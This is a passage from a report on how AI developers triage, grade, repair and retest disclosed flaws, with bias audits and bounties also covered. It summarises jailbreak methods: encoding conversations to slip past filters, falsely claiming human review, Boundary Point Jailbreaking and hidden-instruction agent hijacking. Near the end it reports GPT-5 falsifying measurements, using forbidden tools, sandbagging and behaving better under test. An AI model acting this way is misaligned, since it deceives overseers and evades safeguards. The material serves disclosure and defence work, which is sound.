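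| Reproduction | The same result on the same version, or a specific question about why it didn't appear | Day 1 | Day 14 |
| Severity | A provisional grade, with reasons | Day 1 | Day 16 |
| Assignment | A team with authority to change the system | Day 1 | Day 18 |
| First mitigation | A change that reduces the harm | Days 2–4 | Day 40 |
| Retest | Failure rates for the reported attack, variants of it and harmless requests | Day 5 | Day 48 |
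| Reply | What changed, what remains and the test figures | Day 6 | Day 50 |

Large developers have sometimes roughly matched the urgent pace. The security company Aurascape (2025) says in a press release that OpenAI confirmed a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode on the day it received the report and patched it within two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announces a team to monitor the main channels for bypass reports around the clock. For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

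Early on, most of the time spent on an ordinary flaw goes to reproducing it. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a scientific argument and each decision to a small peer review, so their panel reviewed reports in layers and fully reviewed only those that passed some quick checks. The panel returned most reports at the first layer, most often because the participant had shown a single example of a known kind of failure instead of a systematic flaw. The software also recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide the attempts in which the model behaved well. A developer can get much the same protection by looking up a reporter's session numbers in its own logs.

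The panel had to change its rules during the first day. To keep people interested, it began paying $50 for a good single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, so by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. Both the original standard and the later change frustrated one security engineer, who kept going and earned $2,350, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small payments. They recommend rewarding single examples, but with a limit.

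Assigning a flaw to the right team is harder when a product contains several models. At DEF CON, a filter model called WildGuard was supposed to stop OLMo from answering harmful requests. While working through the reports, the staff realised they had connected the two models more permissively than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of simply returning a refusal. Many of the reports reflected this setting. Sending them all to the people who train OLMo would have started a slow repair for what was partly a configuration error.

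### Grading severity

Anthropic's draft scale for cyber bypasses, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff add up scores for four properties:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
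- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the method.

If the capability gain is zero, the grade is CJS-0, whatever the bypass scores on the other three criteria. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum grade, which staff may raise but not lower. They might raise it if one particular answer is very dangerous, if nobody can mitigate the flaw soon, or if the flaw becomes worse in combination with another open flaw.

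Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to measure how much one model adds to the danger. But the grade for an unchanged bypass falls as rival models improve, and if every developer grades this way, each can dismiss a harmful capability because other developers' models also provide it.

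Other scales weigh different factors. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI models, considers how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects and how easily an attacker can adapt it to new purposes, according to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN combines its measurements into a score from 0 to 10. A bypass that works on ten companies' models but reveals only what any scanner can find would gain points for its reach on 0DIN's scale but stay at CJS-0 on Anthropic's. A developer should therefore give the reporter the individual scores as well as the total.

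CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes another four-part assessment for the US government. Like Anthropic's, it considers how widely a bypass works, what it unlocks and how many people can get it. It adds "depth", which is whether the bypass works only for a single answer, through a longer conversation, or while an agent carries out a long task. Considering depth would help in assessing the email assistant case, because an agent that stays hijacked for an hour can do more damage than one that forwards a single list.

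### When the developer and the reporter disagree

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows what can happen without an agreed way to settle how severe a flaw is. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. On Thursday night Amazon shared a report with US officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

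The administration described the source of the report as a highly credible trusted partner. Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow bypass and said it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing the report, Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

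This is the right kind of test for the dispute, but the results came from the company with the most to lose, and they came after the shutdown. The CJS scale, published afterwards, adopts Anthropic's argument as a rule. Under it, the capability gain is low if weaker models can do the same thing, so Amazon's finding would probably score at or near zero. Amazon is one of the companies helping to draft the scale, which makes the rule look less self-serving than if Anthropic had written it alone.

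CNAS wants the government to have a standing process for such cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, would run it with the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported bypass, try variants, test other developers' models and grade the danger before anyone chose a response, which could range from a patch to cutting off public access. The process would suit a few bypasses with national security implications, but it would do little for a researcher whose ordinary report a developer has marked as trivial.

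Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting those researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leaders signed off, and the published statistics would include each such decision. The developer would keep control of its product, but others could see if it habitually rated flaws as less severe than they were.

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a fuller system called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. Sidhpurwala and colleagues later adopted its model cards and appeal panel for their catalogue of safety hazards. The developer can reject a report if the examples don't show what the reporter claims, the behaviour doesn't violate the model card, or the evidence is statistically weak. If the reporter appeals, the panel can examine evidence that is too sensitive to show the reporter.

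The panel is needed because both reporters and developers can mislead with statistics. Suppose a malware detector's card lists a 10% miss rate for malicious files. A reporter could make the detector look broken by publishing 50 missed files, even if it had checked 1,000 malicious files and so missed only 5%. The developer could dismiss a real flaw by citing performance data that no outsider can check. In either case, the panel could ask for a fair sample.

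A trial at DEF CON tested part of this plan. Reports had to show that OLMo violated its model card, but the panel consisted of people from OLMo's developer and its safety partner, so the trial provides little evidence about independent adjudication. It does show how much depends on what the card claims. The organisers had deliberately made broad claims for OLMo, including that it supported all common uses. After a participant with a policy background got it to give legal advice, some of it false, the panel added to the card that OLMo isn't for legal advice.

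McGregor and colleagues think that this greatly reduces the chance of harm among responsible users. But it can't help people who never read the card, and OLMo would still have answered their legal questions. A developer that repairs flaws by narrowing its promises could close many reports without changing its model. Cattell and colleagues anticipated part of this problem with a "common use" clause, which would bring a use into scope once it became popular enough, even if the developer hadn't planned for it.

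The plan's ideas have spread unevenly. Longpre, a co-author of the DEF CON paper, later led work on the FLARE-AI form, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for independent appeals in August 2026.

### Choosing a mitigation

A developer will often need two repairs, one to reduce the harm quickly and one to address the cause. The times below come from this section's cases where possible and are otherwise rough estimates.

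| Change | Likely time | What it leaves unrepaired | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's instructions | Hours | The trained tendency, and products that use other instructions | The model's behaviour on unrelated requests |
| Returning to an earlier version | About a day | Any flaw that the earlier version shares | Users lose the newer version's improvements and repairs |
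| Adding or retraining a filter | Days to weeks | The model's underlying ability, and attacks the filter doesn't recognise | The system refuses more harmless requests |
| Changing the product, such as removing a tool | A day to several weeks | The same tendency in other products | Users lose a useful feature |
| Retraining the model | Weeks to months | Behaviour that the new training didn't cover | New flaws may appear |

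OpenAI used the two fastest kinds of repair in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it could see the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch might have caused new problems.

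The early diagnosis of ChatGPT's flattery was incomplete. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed unintended effects of the original instructions and said the company had found an antidote. OpenAI later put more of the blame on training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. If so, changing the instructions alone would not have removed the cause.

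Users had complained in public, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked people for speaking up. Publicity suits a flaw like flattery, which anyone could see, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The case therefore doesn't suggest that public complaints would work as quickly for a small developer or a subtle flaw.

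OpenAI had also missed a warning from some of its expert testers, who said before the release that the model felt slightly off. Its automated tests looked good, the users who tried the update liked it, and none of its release checks tested for flattery. OpenAI has since promised to add such a test and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement rather than a measurement. The same rule would be useful when triaging reports, since an experienced reporter may notice a problem before anyone can measure it.

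Filters are more useful against attackers, but they control access to an ability without removing the ability itself. In the 18 days between the government's order and the end of the restrictions, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique against Fable 5 in more than 99% of cases and sends those requests to an older model. Tom's Hardware points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The new filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", so that a bypass that only slightly defeats the filter doesn't reach anything dangerous.

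Developers can often repair the software around a model faster than the model itself. In July 2025 CAISI began testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. It found two vulnerabilities that might let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made these flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a hidden instruction that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

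NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration and the security improvements, but the one-day figure comes from OpenAI. The figure is plausible as a best case because CAISI had early access and a direct contact at the company, and two of the three parts of the attack were conventional software flaws. The initial mistake about severity is relevant to triage because a team that graded each flaw alone might have put both at the bottom of the queue.

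AISI's work with OpenAI took longer because it concerned filters and training as well as software. From May 2025, AISI looked for universal bypasses of OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave AISI prototype safeguards, model versions without some of the usual restrictions, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies, and train its filters further. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

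*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) distinguishes between repairing one example of a flaw and repairing the whole class. Government testers found that they could get past an early filter by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also built a universal bypass that encoded harmful conversations so that the filter missed them. Attackers could have tried another code if Anthropic had blocked only that one, so it restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class.

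According to OpenAI, AISI thought that the company's safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end of their work. CNAS reports that in April 2026, AISI needed only six hours to find a universal bypass of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. A developer therefore can't assume that repairs made for one model will protect the next. The bypass doesn't prove that the 2025 repairs failed, because the model was new and attack methods had improved.

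### How many clean runs are enough

After a repair, staff repeat the attack. The formula for the chance of seeing a rare flaw now works in reverse: if n independent runs produce no failures, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the email assistant, this rate also determines how many contact lists an attacker might get by sending the hidden message to 1,000 people.

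| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Lists stolen per 1,000 messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

A quick approximation is 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. The Wilson interval gave 7% for 50 clean runs because it allows for error at both ends, while this formula allows for it only at the upper end. If one run fails, the developer needs 473 runs in total to support the same 1% claim.

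Fifty clean runs are good evidence that the email assistant has improved, because it failed in 28% of attempts before the repair, and at that rate the chance of 50 clean runs would be less than one in ten million. But a flaw that appears once in a hundred attempts has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 runs, so this test is poor evidence about flaws that rare.

The grader can also misjudge an answer. Developers often use another language model to decide whether an answer is harmful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that such judges tend to label safe answers as unsafe. If a judge mislabels 1% of safe answers, a perfectly repaired system has only a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs. A person should therefore check every apparent failure, along with a sample of the answers that passed.

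Repeating one prompt 300 times tests only that prompt. If a new filter always blocks the reported wording but misses one in ten of its variants, all 300 runs would be clean, while trying 30 different variants once each would have a 96% chance of revealing the gap. A sensible retest repeats the original prompt, tries variants, and includes ordinary requests to check whether the repair has made the product less useful.

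The formula also can't predict what a determined attacker will achieve, because the attempts in a test aren't a random sample of everything attackers might try. CNAS reports that in January 2026 nobody found a universal bypass of one of Anthropic's defences in 198,000 attempts. The 3/n formula would put the success rate below one in 66,000. A month later AISI published a stronger method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that learns from refusals. The attacker distorts a batch of harmful prompts until some get through, then gradually removes the distortion while adjusting the attack text to keep the success rate high. For a severe bypass, the developer should have skilled testers attack the repair, because rerunning old prompts won't reveal what a new method can do.

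The reply to the reporter should include these results, such as "no failures in 300 runs of your prompt on the version released on 3 May, and two failures among 30 variants". This is much more useful than "We have fixed this" because the reporter can check it and can see that the work isn't finished.

### Keeping some test prompts secret

The reporter should send enough examples to reproduce the flaw but, like Transluce, may keep others to check that the repair goes beyond those examples. Suppose a reporter has 40 variants of a bypass, sends 20 and holds back 20. If the repaired system blocks all 20 that the developer saw but eight of the others still work, the developer has probably repaired the examples more than the underlying flaw. The true share of unseen variants that still work is likely to be between 22% and 61%.

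Secrecy matters even more for a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing systems. Maple and colleagues explain that ordinary vulnerability disclosure fits benchmarks badly because a benchmark publicly compares systems rather than reporting a single defect. No patch corresponds to a poor overall score. If the organisers sent developers the failed prompts for repair, the scores could rise without the systems becoming safer in general. The organisers would need new prompts, and could no longer compare new results directly with old ones.

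A benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons measures how often systems give unsafe answers before and after testers apply known jailbreak methods. Across eight open-weight systems, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons publishes its scoring rules and overall results but withholds the attack prompts because they would help attackers, as well as developers who wanted to improve their scores. It keeps the full records for authorised auditors, so outsiders can check a developer's claim without relying on its word. A developer can learn how its safeguards fail in general without seeing the test prompts.

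Three of the systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, possibly because they recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused any request that came with it. A retest can check for this by putting a harmless question, such as how to bake bread, inside the same jailbreak. If the system refuses, the repair has probably trained it to react to the jailbreak's style, and an attacker may only need to change that style.

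Repaired flaws can also return when the developer updates its model. Cattell and colleagues recommend storing the evidence from each accepted report and automatically rerunning it at intervals. The developer can rerun the prompts it has, but a reporter's secret prompts are harder to reuse because testing a hosted model sends them to the developer's servers, where they appear in its logs. The reporter should therefore use only part of the secret set each time and save the rest for later versions.

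## Reporting bias and other algorithmic harm

Every model makes mistakes, so a report of bias has to show a pattern of unequal treatment, not just one bad decision. This requirement affects who can find the flaw and who needs to hear about it.

### Evidence and recipients

Suppose a hiring model passes 20% of male applicants and 15% of equally qualified women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 95% confidence level, an auditor needs about 900 applicants of each sex. A rejected woman knows only that she was rejected, as were 80% of the men. An auditor who can query the model directly may need fewer cases, because they can submit each application twice, changing only the name.

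The report should say which groups the auditor compared, how they decided who belonged to each, and how large the gap is, with a range. It should also explain why the gap is unfair, since two groups can differ in qualifications the job really requires.

Reports should go to the organisation using the system as well as to its developer. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes an algorithm that the city of Rotterdam used to predict welfare fraud. It singled out young single mothers with limited Dutch, and some of the people investigated wrongly lost part of their benefits. A city can stop using such a system without waiting for anyone to retrain it. It can also reopen past decisions, which the developer usually can't do.

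The people affected need to know too, because they may have limited time to appeal. Publication does little to help attackers here, so a short private notice is preferable under the waiting model described earlier.

New York City already requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission yearly bias audits and publish a summary. But the audits only have to compare applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they may not cover disability.

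### The face-recognition audits

The best-documented use of coordinated disclosure for bias involved software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii, in spring 2017. Existing photo collections contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

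The products were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but their error rates differed greatly between groups. Microsoft's product was wrong about 20.8% of roughly 270 darker-skinned women and none of roughly 385 lighter-skinned men. The Wilson intervals for these error rates are 16% to 26% and 0% to 1%, so chance can't explain the gap. Poor photographs don't seem to explain it either. All of Microsoft's errors on the South African portraits, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones, involved darker-skinned women.

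*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes how the auditors adapted the disclosure procedure used in software security. On 19 December 2017, they sent the three companies their paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies 52 days later, on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

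The companies therefore had a private warning, but none had released a fix when the news broke. IBM released one 14 days later. It would have struggled to train, test and release a new model in two weeks, so it had probably started during the notice period or earlier. Microsoft and Face++ took more than four months after the article, so publicity may have mattered more to them. A 90-day disclosure window would have closed before either released a fix.

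IBM and Microsoft both cited the study when they announced their updates. Face++ said less, at least in English. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products with the same portraits, which the auditors had not shared with any company. They added two companies the first audit hadn't named: Amazon, which was selling face recognition to police, and Kairos, a smaller firm that had responded publicly to the first audit.

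| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% | Not tested | 8.7% |
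| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% | Not tested | 6.6% |

According to the error rates in the table, the three named companies made their products much fairer without reducing accuracy for any other group, including lighter-skinned men. Overall accuracy rose because the companies had corrected the largest source of error.

### What the comparison says about naming companies

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit reduced disparities much more in the products it targeted than in the others. Amazon's 2018 results are consistent with this, since they looked like those of IBM and Face++ before those companies fixed their products. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos with these portraits in 2017, so either company might have improved just as much from a worse starting point, or not at all.

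The comparison also involves only five companies, and the auditors didn't choose the named ones at random. They picked the original three partly for their market share, and large companies may have more staff to assign to a repair. Each named company received private notice and press coverage and knew that its rivals were in the same position, so the results can't separate the effects of these three factors.

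A stronger study would test perhaps 20 companies, publicly name a random half and then test them all again. This would be hard to justify, because the auditors would be withholding warnings from customers of the unnamed companies. A more acceptable version would eventually name every company and randomise only the order.

The improvement may also be narrower than it looks. Raji and Buolamwini warn that companies may fix only the groups and tasks that an audit measures, and the published paper gave enough detail for a company to rebuild the collection of portraits and tune its product to them. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms for face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

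Some companies later withdrew products instead of repairing them. In June 2020, during protests over police racism, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to US police. In 2022 Microsoft announced it would retire the gender-guessing feature it had repaired four years earlier. Public naming probably contributed to these decisions, but the protests and the prospect of regulation make its effect impossible to measure.

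### An audit of LinkedIn's candidate search

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) audited the tool that recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn. They did not tell the company about the audit. The full version of the tool costs thousands of dollars a year and requires a meeting with a LinkedIn representative, so they used a cheaper one at $170 a month. They ran 78 queries and collected rankings of about 26,000 people.

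LinkedIn had published its own fairness results in 2019. Its system tries to keep each group's share at the top of the list close to its share of all the candidates found. If 40% of the candidates are women, the first page of 25 should include 10. LinkedIn measures the difference with a quantity called skew:

skew = log(actual share / expected share)

If only six of the 25 people on the page are women, their share is 24% instead of 40%, and the skew is log(0.6), or about −0.51. Equal treatment gives a skew of zero. LinkedIn reported that its correction improved the average skew of the worst-off group in the first 100 places from −0.259 to −0.011, which corresponds to a rise from 77% of the group's expected share to 99%.

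Behzad and colleagues found a less even result, with women getting less than their expected share of the first 25 places in nearly every query. The gap had almost disappeared by about the 75th place, which suggests that LinkedIn applies some correction. But recruiters start at the top and may never open the third page. When the auditors repeated a search on later days, women were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 50.

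Some of the skew is unavoidable, because the first three places can't be exactly 40% female. Behzad and colleagues subtracted this unavoidable part and found that women were still under-represented at the very top. The comparison with LinkedIn's figure is weaker, because it relies on 12 queries, whereas LinkedIn could measure its real traffic.

The auditors also had to guess each candidate's gender from their first name, and their guesses matched manual labels 95% of the time. If errors are equally common in both groups and unrelated to rank, the measured gap is 1 − 2*e* times the true gap, where *e* is the error rate. A true ten-point gap would appear as nine points. For race, which they reduced to two categories, average agreement was only 72%, and the same gap would appear as 4.4 points. Random labelling errors are therefore more likely to hide bias than to create it, but errors that depend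 on rank could do either.

The secrecy kept LinkedIn from adjusting its system for the auditors' searches. Auditors can prevent such adjustments and still give notice by finishing their measurements before contacting the company, as the face-recognition auditors did. The company can then correct factual errors and reply before publication.

### Bias bounties

A company can also invite outsiders to look for bias. In October 2020, Twitter users complained that the site's image-cropping tool tended to cut Black people out of previews. Twitter studied the tool, confirmed that it treated groups unequally and began phasing it out in May 2021. That summer it offered prizes for finding further harms.

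Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) ran from 30 July to 6 August and gave entrants the model and its code. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty and said it would close any bias report sent to the security bounty as "Not Applicable". Entrants had to submit working code and explain why the harm mattered. Judges gave more points for unintentional harms than for ones requiring a doctored image, and more points for harms that were more severe or affected more people.

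Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the winner showed the model preferred slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Other prizewinners found that it seldom chose people with white hair and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Several entrants found similar harms. Unlike a security bounty, a bias programme should pay something for these duplicate reports, because independent confirmation is evidence of a pattern.

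The contest attracted some fair criticism. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* points out that Twitter had opened a fairly unimportant algorithm and that the $7,000 in prizes averaged $1,400 per winner. Kucenko and colleagues report that the Algorithmic Justice League, a US group founded by Joy Buolamwini of the face-recognition audits, noted that the users who first complained got no reward. The group also objected to scoring by the number of people affected, which discourages entrants from looking for harm to small groups such as transgender people. A programme could avoid this by scoring the share of a group harmed.

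Kucenko and colleagues searched for similar programmes in November 2024 and found five in total, all American.

| Organiser and year | Who could enter | What they examined | Prizes | Could entrants publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Anyone with a HackerOne account | Its own cropping model | $7,000 | Yes, after a delay |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | No known limits | A dataset made for the contest | $16,000 | Yes, after a delay |
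| US Department of Defense, 2024 | People based in the US | An open-source language model | $24,000 | Unclear |
| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Selected security researchers | Its customers' systems | Depends on the bias | Unclear |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | The public, with conditions for one contest | Datasets | About $10,000 per contest | Unclear |

Of the four public programmes, only Twitter's examined the organiser's own product, which Twitter was already abandoning. The others may have trained auditors and produced useful methods, but they give little evidence that bounties lead companies to fix biased products.

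Many contests also exclude the people most likely to notice a harm. The first contest from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, asked entrants to build a model that predicts which prompts will produce false or biased answers. It welcomed all skill levels, but somebody who has lost a job because of a biased ranking probably can't build such a model. By contrast, a university contest described in Penn State's *Competition helps expose demographic and cultural biases in generative AI tools* asked only for prompts that exposed bias.

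### Pooling complaints from affected people

Twitter's users could detect a pattern because anyone could post another picture and see how the tool cropped it. A rejected applicant can't rerun the decision or see how the system treated other people. Somebody has to collect many such experiences before they amount to evidence.

Complaint counts alone can't show which group an algorithm harms more. Suppose an organisation receives 300 complaints about a hiring tool, 200 of them from women. If women made up 80% of the applicants, men were twice as likely to complain. The number of applicants in each group usually comes from the employer. Even with that number, complaints are a biased sample, because news coverage prompts more of them and many people never learn that software judged them. A cluster of complaints is therefore a good reason to begin an audit, but it is a poor substitute for the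 audit itself.

Combining complaints from different places is also difficult. Longpre and colleagues found that incident databases sort harms into different categories, which are hard to match up. A complaint is more useful if it records the date, the decision, the organisation, any reason given and the name of the software, if known. People who complain should be able to choose whether to disclose their race, health or other sensitive details, and who may see them.

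People in the EU and the UK can also ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. One reply may reveal little, but a union or charity that gathers several hundred replies can compare scores across groups.

Most affected people need a remedy for themselves as well as the system repaired. The Algorithmic Justice League set up its CRASH project to test ways of routing each report to somebody who could help, such as a lawyer, journalist or community organiser. One of its examples is a tenant locked out of their home by software that recognises Black faces poorly. The tenant needs the landlord to open the door that day, which a bug report to the software's maker won't achieve.

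### Lawsuits, bans and access to data

Auditors of online platforms often have to break the terms of service because their work requires automated data collection or fake accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics who wanted to test hiring websites with fake profiles asked a federal court whether this would be a crime. The judge ruled that merely breaking a site's terms did not violate the CFAA, the main US computer-crime law. A platform can still sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn won such a claim in 2022 against hiQ, a company that had scraped its users' profiles for commercial purposes.

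Platforms have also used account bans and legal threats against researchers. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. AlgorithmWatch ended a similar project on Instagram that summer, after what it described as a threat from Facebook. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even a successful defense takes money and time that a small research group may not have.

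The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook in 2018 to allow public-interest research under its terms. In 2022 it proposed a law that would protect researchers and journalists from liability if they followed rules on users' privacy. A platform couldn't withdraw this legal protection after an embarrassing result. *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (Smith, 2022) lists a similar recommendation from the Algorithmic Justice League, which also wants some form of public disclosure guaranteed.

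The EU has gone further by giving researchers a right to data. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks, which include discrimination. Since 29 October 2025, researchers at recognised research organisations have also been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data. The regulator checks their independence and data security before it orders the platform to provide access.

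Platforms haven't always complied. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The right also doesn't cover many of the systems in this section. A small company's hiring model or a city's fraud detector has too few users to qualify. LinkedIn is large enough, although it could dispute whether its paid recruiting tool is part of the regulated platform.

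### Companies' objections

Facebook defended its 2021 ban by saying that the New York University tool collected information about people who had not consented, and by citing its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the Commission replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The researchers said they collected advertisements, not private posts.

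The privacy objection is stronger against audits like the one of LinkedIn, in which outsiders store thousands of names and guess each person's race. LinkedIn's method encrypts its estimates, combines them and discards them. Behzad and colleagues ask LinkedIn to let auditors use demographic data through a similarly private system, which would largely answer the objection. Fixing bias can also threaten privacy. After the face-recognition audit, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

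Disputes over method are often about which answers to count. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the audit, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Both figures can be correct, but the auditors' figure is more relevant to a customer who uses every answer. Companies and auditors could avoid much of this argument by reporting results at several confidence thresholds and the share of faces each one excludes.

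Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from identifying a person, which is what police use the technology for. That is true, and an auditor shouldn't treat an error rate for one as an error rate for the other. NIST's later results show that the concern about identification was reasonable across the industry, but they don't show whether it applied to Amazon's product, which the company had not submitted for testing.

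Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse an audit, because none of the face-recognition tests needed the companies' code. Trade secrets may still justify limits on deeper access. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can ask the regulator to change a data request that would expose confidential information, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data.

As a further compromise, Behzad and colleagues suggest test accounts that only auditors can find. They had wanted to create fake candidates who were identical except for one characteristic, but LinkedIn's spam and identity checks interfered, and the candidates might have wasted real recruiters' time. With hidden accounts, auditors could run that experiment without seeing LinkedIn's code or misleading recruiters.

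## Reporting misaligned behaviour

Outsiders can test a ranking system with fake candidates because it ranks realistic fakes as it would real people. But they may struggle to measure a language model's misbehaviour at all, because the model may detect a test and behave better than it does elsewhere.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* is a good example of a misalignment report. Apollo, which specialises in testing models for deception, examined GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. The model sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid a regulatory violation, and it broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools. It also sandbagged (deliberately did badly) in tests where doing well would have led to it losing a capability. It deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The goals in its hidden instructions strongly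 affected its behaviour.

GPT-5 produced these results without being attacked, so the reporter must rule out innocent explanations rather than describe an attack. A model that enters a false measurement may be lying, but it may also have misread the units or followed a badly written instruction. Testers can distinguish these explanations by changing one condition at a time. If the false figures appear only when the true ones would break a rule, a misreading is unlikely. If they disappear when the tester deletes an instruction to keep the factory open no matter what, that instruction is part of the cause.

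The report should describe what the model did separately from the reporter's explanation of it. It should also document the whole setup, including hidden instructions, tools, files and permissions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and questioned them as a user would. A transcript of such questioning leaves out much of what influences an agent.

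### Why a lower rate may not mean a repair

Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate *m* when it doesn't recognise a test, never misbehaves when it does, and recognises a share *r* of all tests. The tester will observe a rate of

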